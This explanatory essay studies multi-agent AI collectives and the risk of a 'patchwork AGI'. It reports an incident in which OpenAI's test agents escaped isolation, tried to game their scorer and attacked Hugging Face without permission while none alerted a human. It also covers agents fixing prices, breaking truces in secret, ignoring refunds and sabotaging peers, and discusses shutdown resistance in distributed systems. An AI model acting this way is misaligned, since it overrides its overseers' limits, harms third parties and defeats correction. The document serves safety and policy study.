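A developer who knows what each agent would decide alone may still not know what the group will decide. For example, three agents might review a risky software update that has to meet three safety conditions. If each agent thinks the update fails a different condition, each would reject it on its own. But a majority would think the update meets any given condition, so a program that takes a separate vote on each condition would approve it. To predict the outcome, the developer has to test the rule that combines the agents' answers as well as the agents themselves.

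The outcome also depends on the agents' aims. Suppose the judges vote on p and q, and Member 2 believes p but wants the defendant to win. Member 2 can vote against p, which changes the majority on p and therefore the verdict. Someone who knew the voting rule and every judge's honest opinion would then predict the wrong verdict.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the voting dilemma and concludes that the dilemma bears on how people should design institutions, not on whether group minds exist. If so, a strange vote isn't enough to show that a group has aims of its own. Better evidence would be a group that keeps to an aim for days, divides up the work and holds its members to its decisions. Even without a group mind, a badly designed rule could approve a harmful plan.

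### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence of that kind comes from an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

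OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The agents got around their isolation and set up a shared message board, and a fix OpenAI made in early July failed, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

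The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small share of those OpenAI had launched, and most had impossible tasks. To get a passing score anyway, they began looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

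About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to look for information about the scorer. No person had told them to, and many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI called the attack the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" in a technical report quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

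### Who gave the orders

Nobody appointed a leader, but several agents became coordinators. The most important early one joined about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so the founder sent it notes on the work so far and let it take over the research. The new coordinator complained in its reasoning that too many agents were duplicating one another's efforts. It divided the problem into several lines of work and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

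While it was active, this coordinator sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other agents took on similar roles. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, and 9 had received work traceable to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

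The coordinator had a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but it didn't control the group. About 90% of assignments came from other agents. Other agents also led the attack on Hugging Face, assigning newcomers to "lanes" so that each worked on a different part. The board therefore had a hierarchy, but no agent was in charge of all of it. In List and Pettit's terms, no single authority settled what the group thought.

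### Rules the agents made for themselves

The agents also developed rules for sharing work. An agent could declare itself the "owner" of a file or project, post HOLD to make others wait, or post VETO to block a plan. In one case, a shared file vanished while its owner wasn't responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked it and took charge again.

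The rules sometimes stopped agents from doing things they were considering. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

But the agents could also obey the board instead of people. One agent found login details for an outside service and reasoned that it was allowed to try them because the board had posted no HOLD against it. A few agents that noticed something alarming told the board but no one at OpenAI. The agents were treating the group as a source of permission, which is much more like how members of an organisation behave than how traders in a market do.

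The rules also often failed. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that its work had been overwritten despite a HOLD, and suspected a reckless or hostile colleague. After one agent accidentally gave an order under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing important messages so that others could check who had sent them. At least one agent then acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

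Some of these habits outlasted the agents that began them. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and started signing messages too, although Wijk and colleagues did not study that period. A group that passes on its customs could, like a company, continue as its members change.

### Taking risks for the group

The clearest sign of joint action is that some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so a lone agent never learns how the scorer responded. A group has a small advantage, because one member can risk submitting while the others record what happens.

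Coordinators sent recruiters to find volunteers for such experiments, usually agents with little budget left. One agent agreed, reasoning that it should "obey collective", and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have given in.

In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, who studies the political economy of superintelligence at Anthropic, says he found this preference for collective effort over individual goals striking. But many volunteers had less to lose than the word "sacrifice" suggests. They believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer to their task in a forbidden way, so they expected to fail whether or not they volunteered.

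Not all of them were so resigned. One volunteer still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it until others persuaded it to go ahead, but the agent that first proposed one type of experiment backed out when its turn came. It estimated that an ambitious version might pose a risk of more than 20% to its own task, and would help only in a case it considered less than 5% likely.

### Why almost everyone joined the attack

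On 11 July one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

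| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

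Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most joined because they had the same problem, saw that others had made progress and thought the attack might help. One agent admitted that the attack was out of scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were already taking part.

This kind of unity doesn't need a leader, so it is hard to prevent by removing one. The agents in the attack also dissented very little. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. They found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise notes no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm.

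### How far the group was a single agent

The agents on the board had a shared aim and acted on it for days. They also had something like a shared belief, which was false. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI ran no such check. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of the board's creation, and they could have submitted them for full marks. Instead, they spent the following days trying to get past the imagined check and never found a general way to do it.

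List and Pettit's definition also requires that these views and aims be the group's own, and the evidence for that is weaker. Each agent was trying to pass its test, and each could reach the same mistaken belief by reading the same paper. Those individual aims and a habit of helping other agents could explain most of the events, even if the group had no mind of its own. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might account for the habit.

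The board's members could act together against people's wishes, which matters more for the patchwork scenario than whether the board had a mind. This directly supports claim 2, that a group pursues goals as a unit. However, the conditions were unusually favourable. About 95% of the attackers ran on one research model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers worked inside one company's systems, faced the same obstacle and had no competing owners. Wijk and colleagues saw almost no free-riding and only a few explicit trades, so the board is little evidence about agents that have to bargain.

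The shared aim also came from the tests and would no longer have mattered once they ended. To dominate a market, a collective would need an aim that lasted for months or years.

The incident provides almost no evidence on claims 1 and 3. The agents did cybersecurity work, not the full range of human tasks, and they had no customers to win or income to invest. The evidence on claim 4, resistance to correction, is mixed. The early fix failed, and agents kept breaking into parts of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. But most of the attackers, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't identify, so Hugging Face faced a weakened group when it shut out the remaining agents the next day. Mother Jones reports that Cotra nevertheless wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway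 to a full AI takeover. She gave great weight to how quickly the agents' abilities and coordination had grown.

Some of that coordination may have been weaker than it appears in the record. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and only six days on site, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They warn that the model often adopted the attacking agents' point of view and may have exaggerated how impressive and well organised they were. Wijk called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the accounts of what the agents were thinking.

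### Anthropic's less orderly groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published thirteen days before that investigation, describes agents working together much less successfully. In its experiments, agents struggled to treat one another as lasting colleagues when there was no clear hierarchy, and giving them one didn't help much.

In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy browser game. Some groups could organise themselves, some received a list of teams to form, and some were told to follow assignments from an agent designated "CEO". The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running on Opus 4.8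 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by having each agent keep to its own files. Only groups running on Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of their work.

Agents running on the same model also tended to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. In another test, agents shared a queue for running jobs. They all tried to get ahead by sending requests as fast as they could, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. These agents behaved almost identically, but they weren't acting as one. Each was trying to get ahead of the others, and the plan failed because they all used it.

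In a pricing game, similarity had the opposite effect. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list, much like the pricing algorithms that Tomašev and colleagues mention. These agents had separate aims that happened to favour cooperation.

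Groups were worse at combining what their members knew. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. As in List and Pettit's examples, the group's decision depended on how its members' views were combined.

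Anthropic told three copies of the same model to each rewrite one shared program in a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. The agents repeatedly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. Many runs with the older models either ended when one agent forced the others out or never reached a settlement. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out.

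### What explains the difference

The groups faced very different situations:

| | Message board | Game | Shared program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 1,200 | 10 to 80 | 3 |
| Time | About five days | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| Aims | Separate tasks, one common obstacle | One joint project | Conflicting instructions |
| Work | Many searches that agents could pursue separately | Code in which each part affected others | One program that could use only one language |

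The difference in aims probably matters most. Nearly all the attackers were copies of a single model, but so were the three agents fighting over one program, and those three turned on each other within hours. Sharing a model doesn't make agents loyal to one another. On the message board, one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others at no loss to itself, whereas in the dispute over languages, any progress by one agent set back the other two.

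The type of work matters too. Much of the board's work consisted of searching for weaknesses, and a search is easy to divide. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 software projects. Mythos Preview agents using the forum found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, and specialised in particular kinds of flaw without being told to. Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look, and without those, the two methods were about equally efficient. The group's freedom to choose where to search therefore explains much of its apparent advantage, but its members didn't get in one another's way, whereas agents building a game did.

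The board also gave agents more chances to find an organisation that worked. Agents chose whether to join, those with large budgets became coordinators, and agents copied one another's useful habits. Anthropic's "CEO" had a title from the start but no record of giving good advice. These differences might explain why informal leaders achieved more than an appointed one, though nobody has tested this directly.

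The effects of differences between the models, including OpenAI's training for teamwork, are harder to separate from those of other factors. In Anthropic's tests, newer models usually coordinated better, so some of the failures may be due to older models. But Anthropic warns that stronger models can also be quicker to use force against one another.

The two investigations measured success differently. Anthropic judged its game-building groups mainly by what they produced, while Wijk and colleagues described how the agents on the message board organised themselves. Judged by results, the message board did badly too, because it never reached its main goal. Anthropic's agents also had some success in organising themselves, since they formed specialities, fixed prices and negotiated truces. The difference in ability is probably smaller than the headlines about a swarm and a failed game suggest.

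Members of a patchwork AGI would often work for different owners, so the dispute over the shared program may be a better guide to their behaviour than the message board. Conflicting instructions made most of the older models fight, and agents that fight are unlikely to form a unified collective. Mythos 5 was much better at making peace. In many of the truces, agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide, as their owners would want. But in several runs the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to choose the best language, and the two losers abandoned their original instructions to accept the result. If agents from rival companies did the same, their owners' competing interests would no longer stop them from acting as one.

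## How a collective of agents could outcompete other firms

To outcompete other firms, a group of agents that share a plan must also grow without becoming slow and expensive, which few companies manage for long. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that one giant firm doesn't do everything because firms and markets both have costs. A bakery that buys flour has to find a mill, agree on a price and enforce the contract. If it owns the mill, it avoids those costs but has more to manage, and managers make more mistakes as a firm grows. A firm stops growing when doing one more job itself would cost as much as paying somebody else to do it.

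AI agents could lower both kinds of cost. Firms might shrink and buy more from one another if agents could find suppliers and settle contracts almost for free, but a single firm might keep growing if its agents worked together extremely well. A runaway collective would need agents that work together that well. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all at Google DeepMind, study this ability in *Organizing Intelligence* with a mathematical model of firms that can employ people, AI agents or both.

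### Competence and coordination

The model separates competence, which is how well an agent does tasks on its own, from coordination, which is how well it works with others as the group grows. Most AI tests mix the two or ignore them.

In the main example, firms need both coding and writing. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

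L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone scores 2 / (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. The harmonic mean gives most weight to the weaker skill, just as good software is of little use if nobody can understand the instructions. Six coders together still score 1.8, because their average skills are still 9 in coding and 1 in writing. But a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so it scores 5.

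Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence". An AI system with a skill of 4 at both tasks would score 4, more than twice as much as any of these people alone but still less than the team. The commercial argument for a patchwork is that specialists who each fail half the job can together beat a decent generalist.

Coordination determines how large a firm should be. If a firm has m workers with average coordination c, each produces:

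output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing the work, which is large for the first few workers and then levels off. The last term is the cost of keeping up with colleagues. When c is below 1, that cost keeps rising as the firm grows and eventually outweighs the gain. Output per worker peaks at:

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

| Coordination | Best firm size |
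|---|---|
| 0.75 (coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.90 | about 16 |
| 0.97 (specialist coordinators) | about 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Six coders and six writers produce 165.3 units in total as two firms of six, but 158.9 as a single firm of twelve, a loss of about 4%. The loss grows with firm size. In a balanced firm of 100, each person would produce about 8.9 units, compared with 13.8 in the firms of six.

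The example also includes coordinators, who have a skill of only 1 at both tasks and would rank last on any test of individual ability. Yet adding one to a team of six specialists raises the firm's output from about 83 units to 91, because the specialists work together better. A good orchestrator could be similarly valuable to a group of AI agents even if it were bad at the tasks the other agents do.

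In this model, only better coordination leads to giant firms. Competence doesn't affect a firm's best size. If an AI system became ten times better at coding and writing, every firm using it would produce ten times as much, but none would have a new reason to grow.

The numbers are only illustrative. Imas and colleagues call this formula a little "ad hoc" and chose it to make the example concrete. Their general results rest on broader assumptions about how output changes with size.

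### Why a large market could pass to one firm

Human firms are limited because people can only pay attention to so much, lose information when they hand work over, and care about their own careers. Copies of an AI model might avoid some of these problems. Imas and colleagues point out that copies can pass each other an entire codebase or a complete record of their work, and pursue a common objective. But copies may not share an objective. Anthropic found that three copies with conflicting instructions sabotaged one another.

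If the coordination exponent rose above 1, adding agents would make every agent more productive, however large the firm already was. At 1.05, a large firm that became 1,000 times larger would produce about 41% more per agent, so each unit would cost about 29% less. At 0.95, the same growth would reduce output per agent by 29%. A small improvement in coordination can therefore give a large firm a cost advantage that no smaller competitor can match.

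But the giant firm also has to sell what it makes. Imas and colleagues compare two markets:

- **A deep market**, where buyers will take any amount at the same price. Here a larger firm can always use its lower costs to expand, and one giant AI firm ends up with nearly all the sales.
- **A niche market**, where buyers want at most 200 units. Two human firms of seven can already make 182, so a firm with a million agents would have almost nobody to sell to.

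Online customer support might resemble the deep market, and antique church organ repair might resemble the niche market. In the niche market, human firms and mixed firms of people and AI survive even after AI coordination passes 1. All the coders and writers keep their jobs, but some human coordinators lose theirs.

The exact result applies to a market that grows without limit. If coordination is below 1, each firm's share shrinks towards zero. If it is above 1, almost all output comes from firms about as large as the market itself. Real markets are finite, so a firm wouldn't suddenly take over when its coordination passed 1.

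A dominant firm might not have many agents. As coordination improves further, each agent produces more, while demand grows more slowly, so the firm can serve the whole market with fewer agents. An overseer who looked only for very large groups could miss such a firm.

### How human firms could disappear suddenly

In another of Imas and colleagues' examples, an AI system has a skill of 4 at both tasks. A copy costs 1 to run, and people can earn 1 elsewhere, so AI agents and people cost a firm the same. The AI's skills stay fixed while its coordination improves.

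At a coordination level of 0.80, each AI copy in a firm of the best size produces about 12.2 units, compared with 13.8 for each person in a balanced human firm, so the human firms survive. At 0.85, each copy produces about 13.7 units, nearly as much as a person. Just above that point, AI firms become cheaper, every human-only firm closes, and the number of employed specialists falls from twelve to zero.

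The AI wins by working in larger groups, even though it never becomes as competent as the human teams, scoring 4 to their 5. Each group has only about 11 copies of the AI, so many small AI firms replace the human ones, and no single collective takes over the market.

Displacement is gradual when people and AI work in the same firm. In a second example, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while both skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A mixed firm steadily replaces its specialists with copies, and no specialists are left when the skills reach about 3.3. Staff in the mixed firm would see this coming, but people in a human-only firm might notice little until a rival's costs fell below theirs.

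### What the model leaves out

The model describes what would happen if coordination reached a certain level, but it doesn't predict whether or when that will happen. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios "are not empirical forecasts". They expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to make it harder for a single giant firm to form.

The model also doesn't include intent or misaligned goals. The giant firm takes over because its costs are lower, without seeking power, deceiving anyone or resisting correction, so an entirely obedient AI firm would win the same market.

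The giant firm in the model also makes no profit. Anyone can rent the same AI at the same price, so if the giant charged more than its costs, a newcomer could undercut and replace it. The firm therefore has enormous sales but no surplus to spend on defending itself. To accumulate resources, a real collective would need something its rivals couldn't rent or copy, such as a secret way of organising agents, reserved computing power or exclusive customer data.

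The AI workers in the model are also copies of one type, whereas a patchwork AGI would consist of complementary specialists. Specialists could make a group more competent, just as mixing coders and writers does. But the reasons for expecting AI to coordinate so well apply best to copies, which have the same internal representations and can share their work without translating it. The variety in a patchwork might therefore make it harder for its agents to coordinate.

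Current AI teams fall well short of the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord that put the equivalent of c between 0.48 and 0.68. They think these estimates understate the economic value of teams, which can also finish work sooner. Under the illustrative formula, agents in that range would work best in firms of two to four.

Early business data are consistent with AI having become more competent without getting much better at coordinating. Startups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than similar companies and have fewer layers of management. Headcounts can mislead, though, because a startup with ten employees might also run a thousand agents. Imas and colleagues want researchers to include spending on agents when they measure a firm's size, which would make it easier to notice a large AI collective inside a company that looks small.

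### How quickly agents could spread

Tomašev and colleagues consider a slow and a fast route to a dense economy of agents. The slow route follows the productivity J-curve, in which companies first spend money reorganising around a major new technology, so measured productivity dips before it rises. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around many small motors.

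An insurer that adopts AI agents might go through something similar. It would have to clean up its records, decide which claims an agent may approve and retrain its staff, while paying for both the new system and the old one. If most companies needed years to do this, regulators would have time to prepare.

In the fast case, which Tomašev and colleagues call "hyper-adoption", connecting an agent takes almost no effort. The insurer could add one in an afternoon and replace it the next day, and safeguards might not keep up.

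Some evidence supports each. Downloads of tools for connecting agents have grown many times over, as the MCP figures showed. Yet Imas and colleagues report that chatbots have so far had very little effect on total earnings or working hours, although most of that research predates the spread of agents. A standard connection makes an agent easier to install, but the insurer still has to decide who is responsible when the agent wrongly rejects a claim.

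The two cases could also happen side by side. An established insurer has to replace old systems, while a new one built around agents doesn't. A collective could grow during the years older firms spend reorganising. But every other new company using the same agents could too, and the runaway scenario depends on how fast one group grows compared with the rest.

Suppose a collective starts with 1% of a market. If its sales grow by 10% a month and its rivals' by 5%, it will take about eight years to reach half the market. If its sales double every month instead, it will take about seven months. A competition authority could investigate and act in the first case but might still be collecting documents in the second.

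Even if change has been slow so far, it could speed up later. In Imas and colleagues' model, an economy close to a tipping point can reorganise after an improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark.

### Whether careless agents would win

Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents that skip safety checks will undercut careful ones. They link this to adverse selection, which the economist George Akerlof made famous with the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling.

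Suppose a careful agent costs $1.10 a job to run and a careless one costs $1.00. If half the agents are careful but buyers can't tell which, buyers might offer an average price of $1.05. The careful agents lose 5 cents on every job and leave the market. Buyers then learn that only careless agents remain.

The careful agent might be the better bargain. If its checks prevent one $50 mistake in every hundred jobs, they save the buyer an average of 50 cents per job and cost only 10 cents. A buyer who could verify this would pay more, which is why Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates. But if the mistake harms someone else, for example by leaking a stranger's medical records, even a well-informed buyer may choose the cheaper agent.

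Vending-Bench, a set of business simulations by the AI safety company Andon Labs, offers some evidence on whether bad behaviour is profitable. In the main version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Futurism reports that in a competitive version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, which leads to price wars.

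One result supports the worry. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but performed worse in the simulations. The company found none of the deceptive or power-seeking tactics that some of those models had used, although Opus 4.8 still sometimes fixed prices. Other differences between the models may also explain why it earned less.

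In a later test, however, GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, while Claude Opus 5 paid unhappy customers just $8.54 across six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, Claude reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

The GPT-5.6 Sol result shows that a more capable or better-organised agent can behave well and still compete. Careless agents have the clearest advantage when competitors are otherwise evenly matched. But refunds aren't the same as safety checks, and comparisons between a few models can't show how a whole market would behave.

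### When agents keep prices high

Sellers can also make money by not competing. Tomašev and colleagues mention pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating, a result from a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. The algorithms used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices, records how profitable each one is in each situation and gradually favours the best. When one program undercut the other, a price war followed, and then prices slowly recovered.

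The threat of a price war can make high prices stable. Suppose two sellers share a profit of $100 a week by charging the same high price. One could undercut the other and take the whole $100 this week, but the price war would leave both with nothing afterwards. If a seller values next week's money at δ times this week's, keeping the high price is worth 50/(1 − δ), which is at least 100 when δ is 0.5 or more. With n sellers, the condition becomes:

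δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Ten sellers would each need a δ of at least 0.9, because each would gain more by undercutting the others and get a smaller share of the profit from colluding. On this reasoning, an agent market with many independent sellers should be harder to rig than one with two or three.

Q-learning programs are not very practical for colluding on prices because they often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026). Language models need no special training to set prices, and Fish and colleagues found that they could also keep prices above the competitive level.

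The result depends heavily on how a company sets the agents up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer, so prices should fall almost to cost. They paired seven older learning programs in every possible combination, and 25 of the 28 pairs had prices near cost after 10 million rounds.

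Language models didn't always follow this pattern. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high when they played against each other. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits. Every 25 rounds, they set the probability of charging each price, and the software used those probabilities to pick prices until the next update. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards cost.

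Markets that mixed different set-ups could produce a more complicated pattern. One agent set a high price, the other learned to charge slightly less, and the first occasionally cut its price to win back some sales. Both prices stayed above cost. An inspector who checked only the model and its prompt could miss this, because pricing also depends on what an agent sees and how often it acts.

Bichler and colleagues also found that language models earned more than older programs, mainly because they adapted faster. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that could see their rival's price and calculate what they would have earned at every other price. A group of AI agents might likewise make most of its money while its competitors were still learning, and lose its lead once those competitors had equally good information.

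High prices alone don't prove that agents have formed a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that researchers also have to show how the other sellers would respond if one undercut them. If they would punish it, the agents have an enforced cartel. If they would do nothing, the agents may have kept prices high only because they misunderstood the market. Better information might correct that misunderstanding, but it could make a real cartel more effective.

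Collusion may also be harder to sustain when sellers differ. Most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out. Real sellers would use different models, instructions and data, and some would be less patient. In the two-seller example, an agent with a δ of 0.4 would break the arrangement even if its partner was patient enough to keep to it.

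AI agents have made explicit agreements too, but don't always keep them. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In the later Arena tests, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both its rivals.

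Price-fixing could give a collective money to spend, but it is a poor way to eliminate competitors, because high prices keep weak sellers in business and attract new competitors. A collective that wanted the market to itself would usually have to charge less than its rivals, or stop them from getting supplies or reaching customers.

### Whether any group has driven out its rivals

None of these experiments shows a group of agents driving its rivals out of a market. The closest evidence concerns individual agents that pull ahead of the rest or try to control them.

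In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models compete as shopkeepers. Each started with $22,500, bid against the others for a limited supply of goods, then set its prices and wrote a slogan. The slogan affected which customers noticed the shop, and those customers bought from the cheapest seller they noticed. The market ran for six rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

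Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of $36,589, while half of the models made less than $1,500. Early success made later success easier, because a shop that bought enough stock early had more money for the next auction. Shops that won no stock had nothing to sell. By the end, only about 40% of the shops were still active.

However, Zheng and colleagues describe the outcome as an oligopoly with several winners rather than a monopoly. The four largest shops' combined share rose from 23% to 33%, and the ranking of the shops kept changing. Many of the losers did badly because they were poor at bidding. One model earned nothing in any run because it never submitted a valid bid.

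The experiment therefore supports one part of the scenario, that an early lead can provide the resources for a larger one. But each shop worked for itself, and six rounds are too few to tell whether the leaders would have taken everything. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might compete more evenly or open larger leads.

Some agents in Andon Labs' simulations tried to gain power over competitors more directly. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, aiming for "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", which would have let it dictate the competitor's prices. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without anyone suggesting it and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

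These tactics come closer to the runaway scenario than price-fixing does, because the agent would gain control over its rivals as well as money. The agent wouldn't need better products or lower costs, only control of something its rivals need. In a real agent market, that might be computing power, a payment system or the registry that buyers use to find sellers. But one agent's plan to control a rival isn't evidence that a group could carry it out. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat Opus 5 despite Opus 5's wholesale business.

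A collective could also benefit from weaknesses in the buyers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested a simulated market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, and some sellers could manipulate them. A group with thousands of fast agents might win sales by always answering first, even if its prices and services were no better than anyone else's.

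The agents in that market did not learn from earlier deals. Real buyers might compare more offers after a few bad purchases, or switch to a better shopping agent, and the collective would then lose that advantage.

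## Why a distributed system could be hard to stop or correct

A collective that dominated a market would be much less dangerous if somebody could reliably switch it off. Tomašev and colleagues warn that it might use its resources to resist. But a group can also be hard to stop even when none of its members objects to stopping.

### Structure and self-protection

*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes an imaginary delivery network that becomes hard to control without anyone intending it. Planning agents supply routes, checking agents verify them, dispatching agents send out vehicles, and repair agents maintain the communication links. At first every trip needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it.

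Then the agents get better at their jobs. The checkers keep verified routes for reuse, and the repairers learn to restore broken links. The next time the supervisor withholds routes, vehicles enter the closed region anyway, because a checker has passed an old route to a dispatcher over a repaired link. Every agent has kept to its role, but withholding routes no longer closes the region.

Han and Boyle consider an intervention J good enough only if it meets two conditions:

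Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Risk is the worst-case chance of the forbidden outcome, here a vehicle entering a closed region. Service is the amount of useful work that continues. Suppose the supervisor can accept a risk of up to 1% and needs at least 80% of other deliveries to go ahead. Withholding routes might meet both conditions at first, with a risk of 0.5% and service of 95%. Once the agents reuse old routes, the risk might rise to 30%. Shutting down the network would remove the risk but stop every delivery, so the supervisor no longer has an acceptable option.

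This kind of difficulty requires only that the network has several ways to produce an effect and that the supervisor doesn't control them all. To resist deliberately, the agents would need an aim that a shutdown would frustrate, some awareness that a shutdown was possible, and the means to prevent it. A group would also have to coordinate its defence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals. So far there is less evidence of groups doing this than of agents evading restrictions for other reasons. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were mainly trying to pass their tests.

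A supervisor may find it hard to tell whether an agent is undoing an intervention by mistake or resisting it. If the supervisor cuts a link to stop deliveries, a repair agent may restore it because it looks broken. If the agent has no stake in the outcome, telling it that the cut was intentional should solve the problem. But if the agent is protecting the network, it learns from the same message what the supervisor is trying to do.

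Agents scattered across many owners are hard to find, but being scattered also makes it hard for them to plan a common defence. To plan together, agents usually need shared channels, shared records or an orchestrator, which overseers can cut off. Copies of one model might need less communication. Pricing agents have kept prices high without exchanging messages, although defending a whole network is much more complicated than matching a price.

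### Recognising a patchwork AGI

If a network became general gradually, as companies added new agents, a regulator with special legal powers over any AGI would never have a finished system to test. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to follow trends as well as set thresholds.

Overseers would mainly look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would also track the hardest tasks the best teams could complete, and how often new partnerships between agents led to new kinds of ability.

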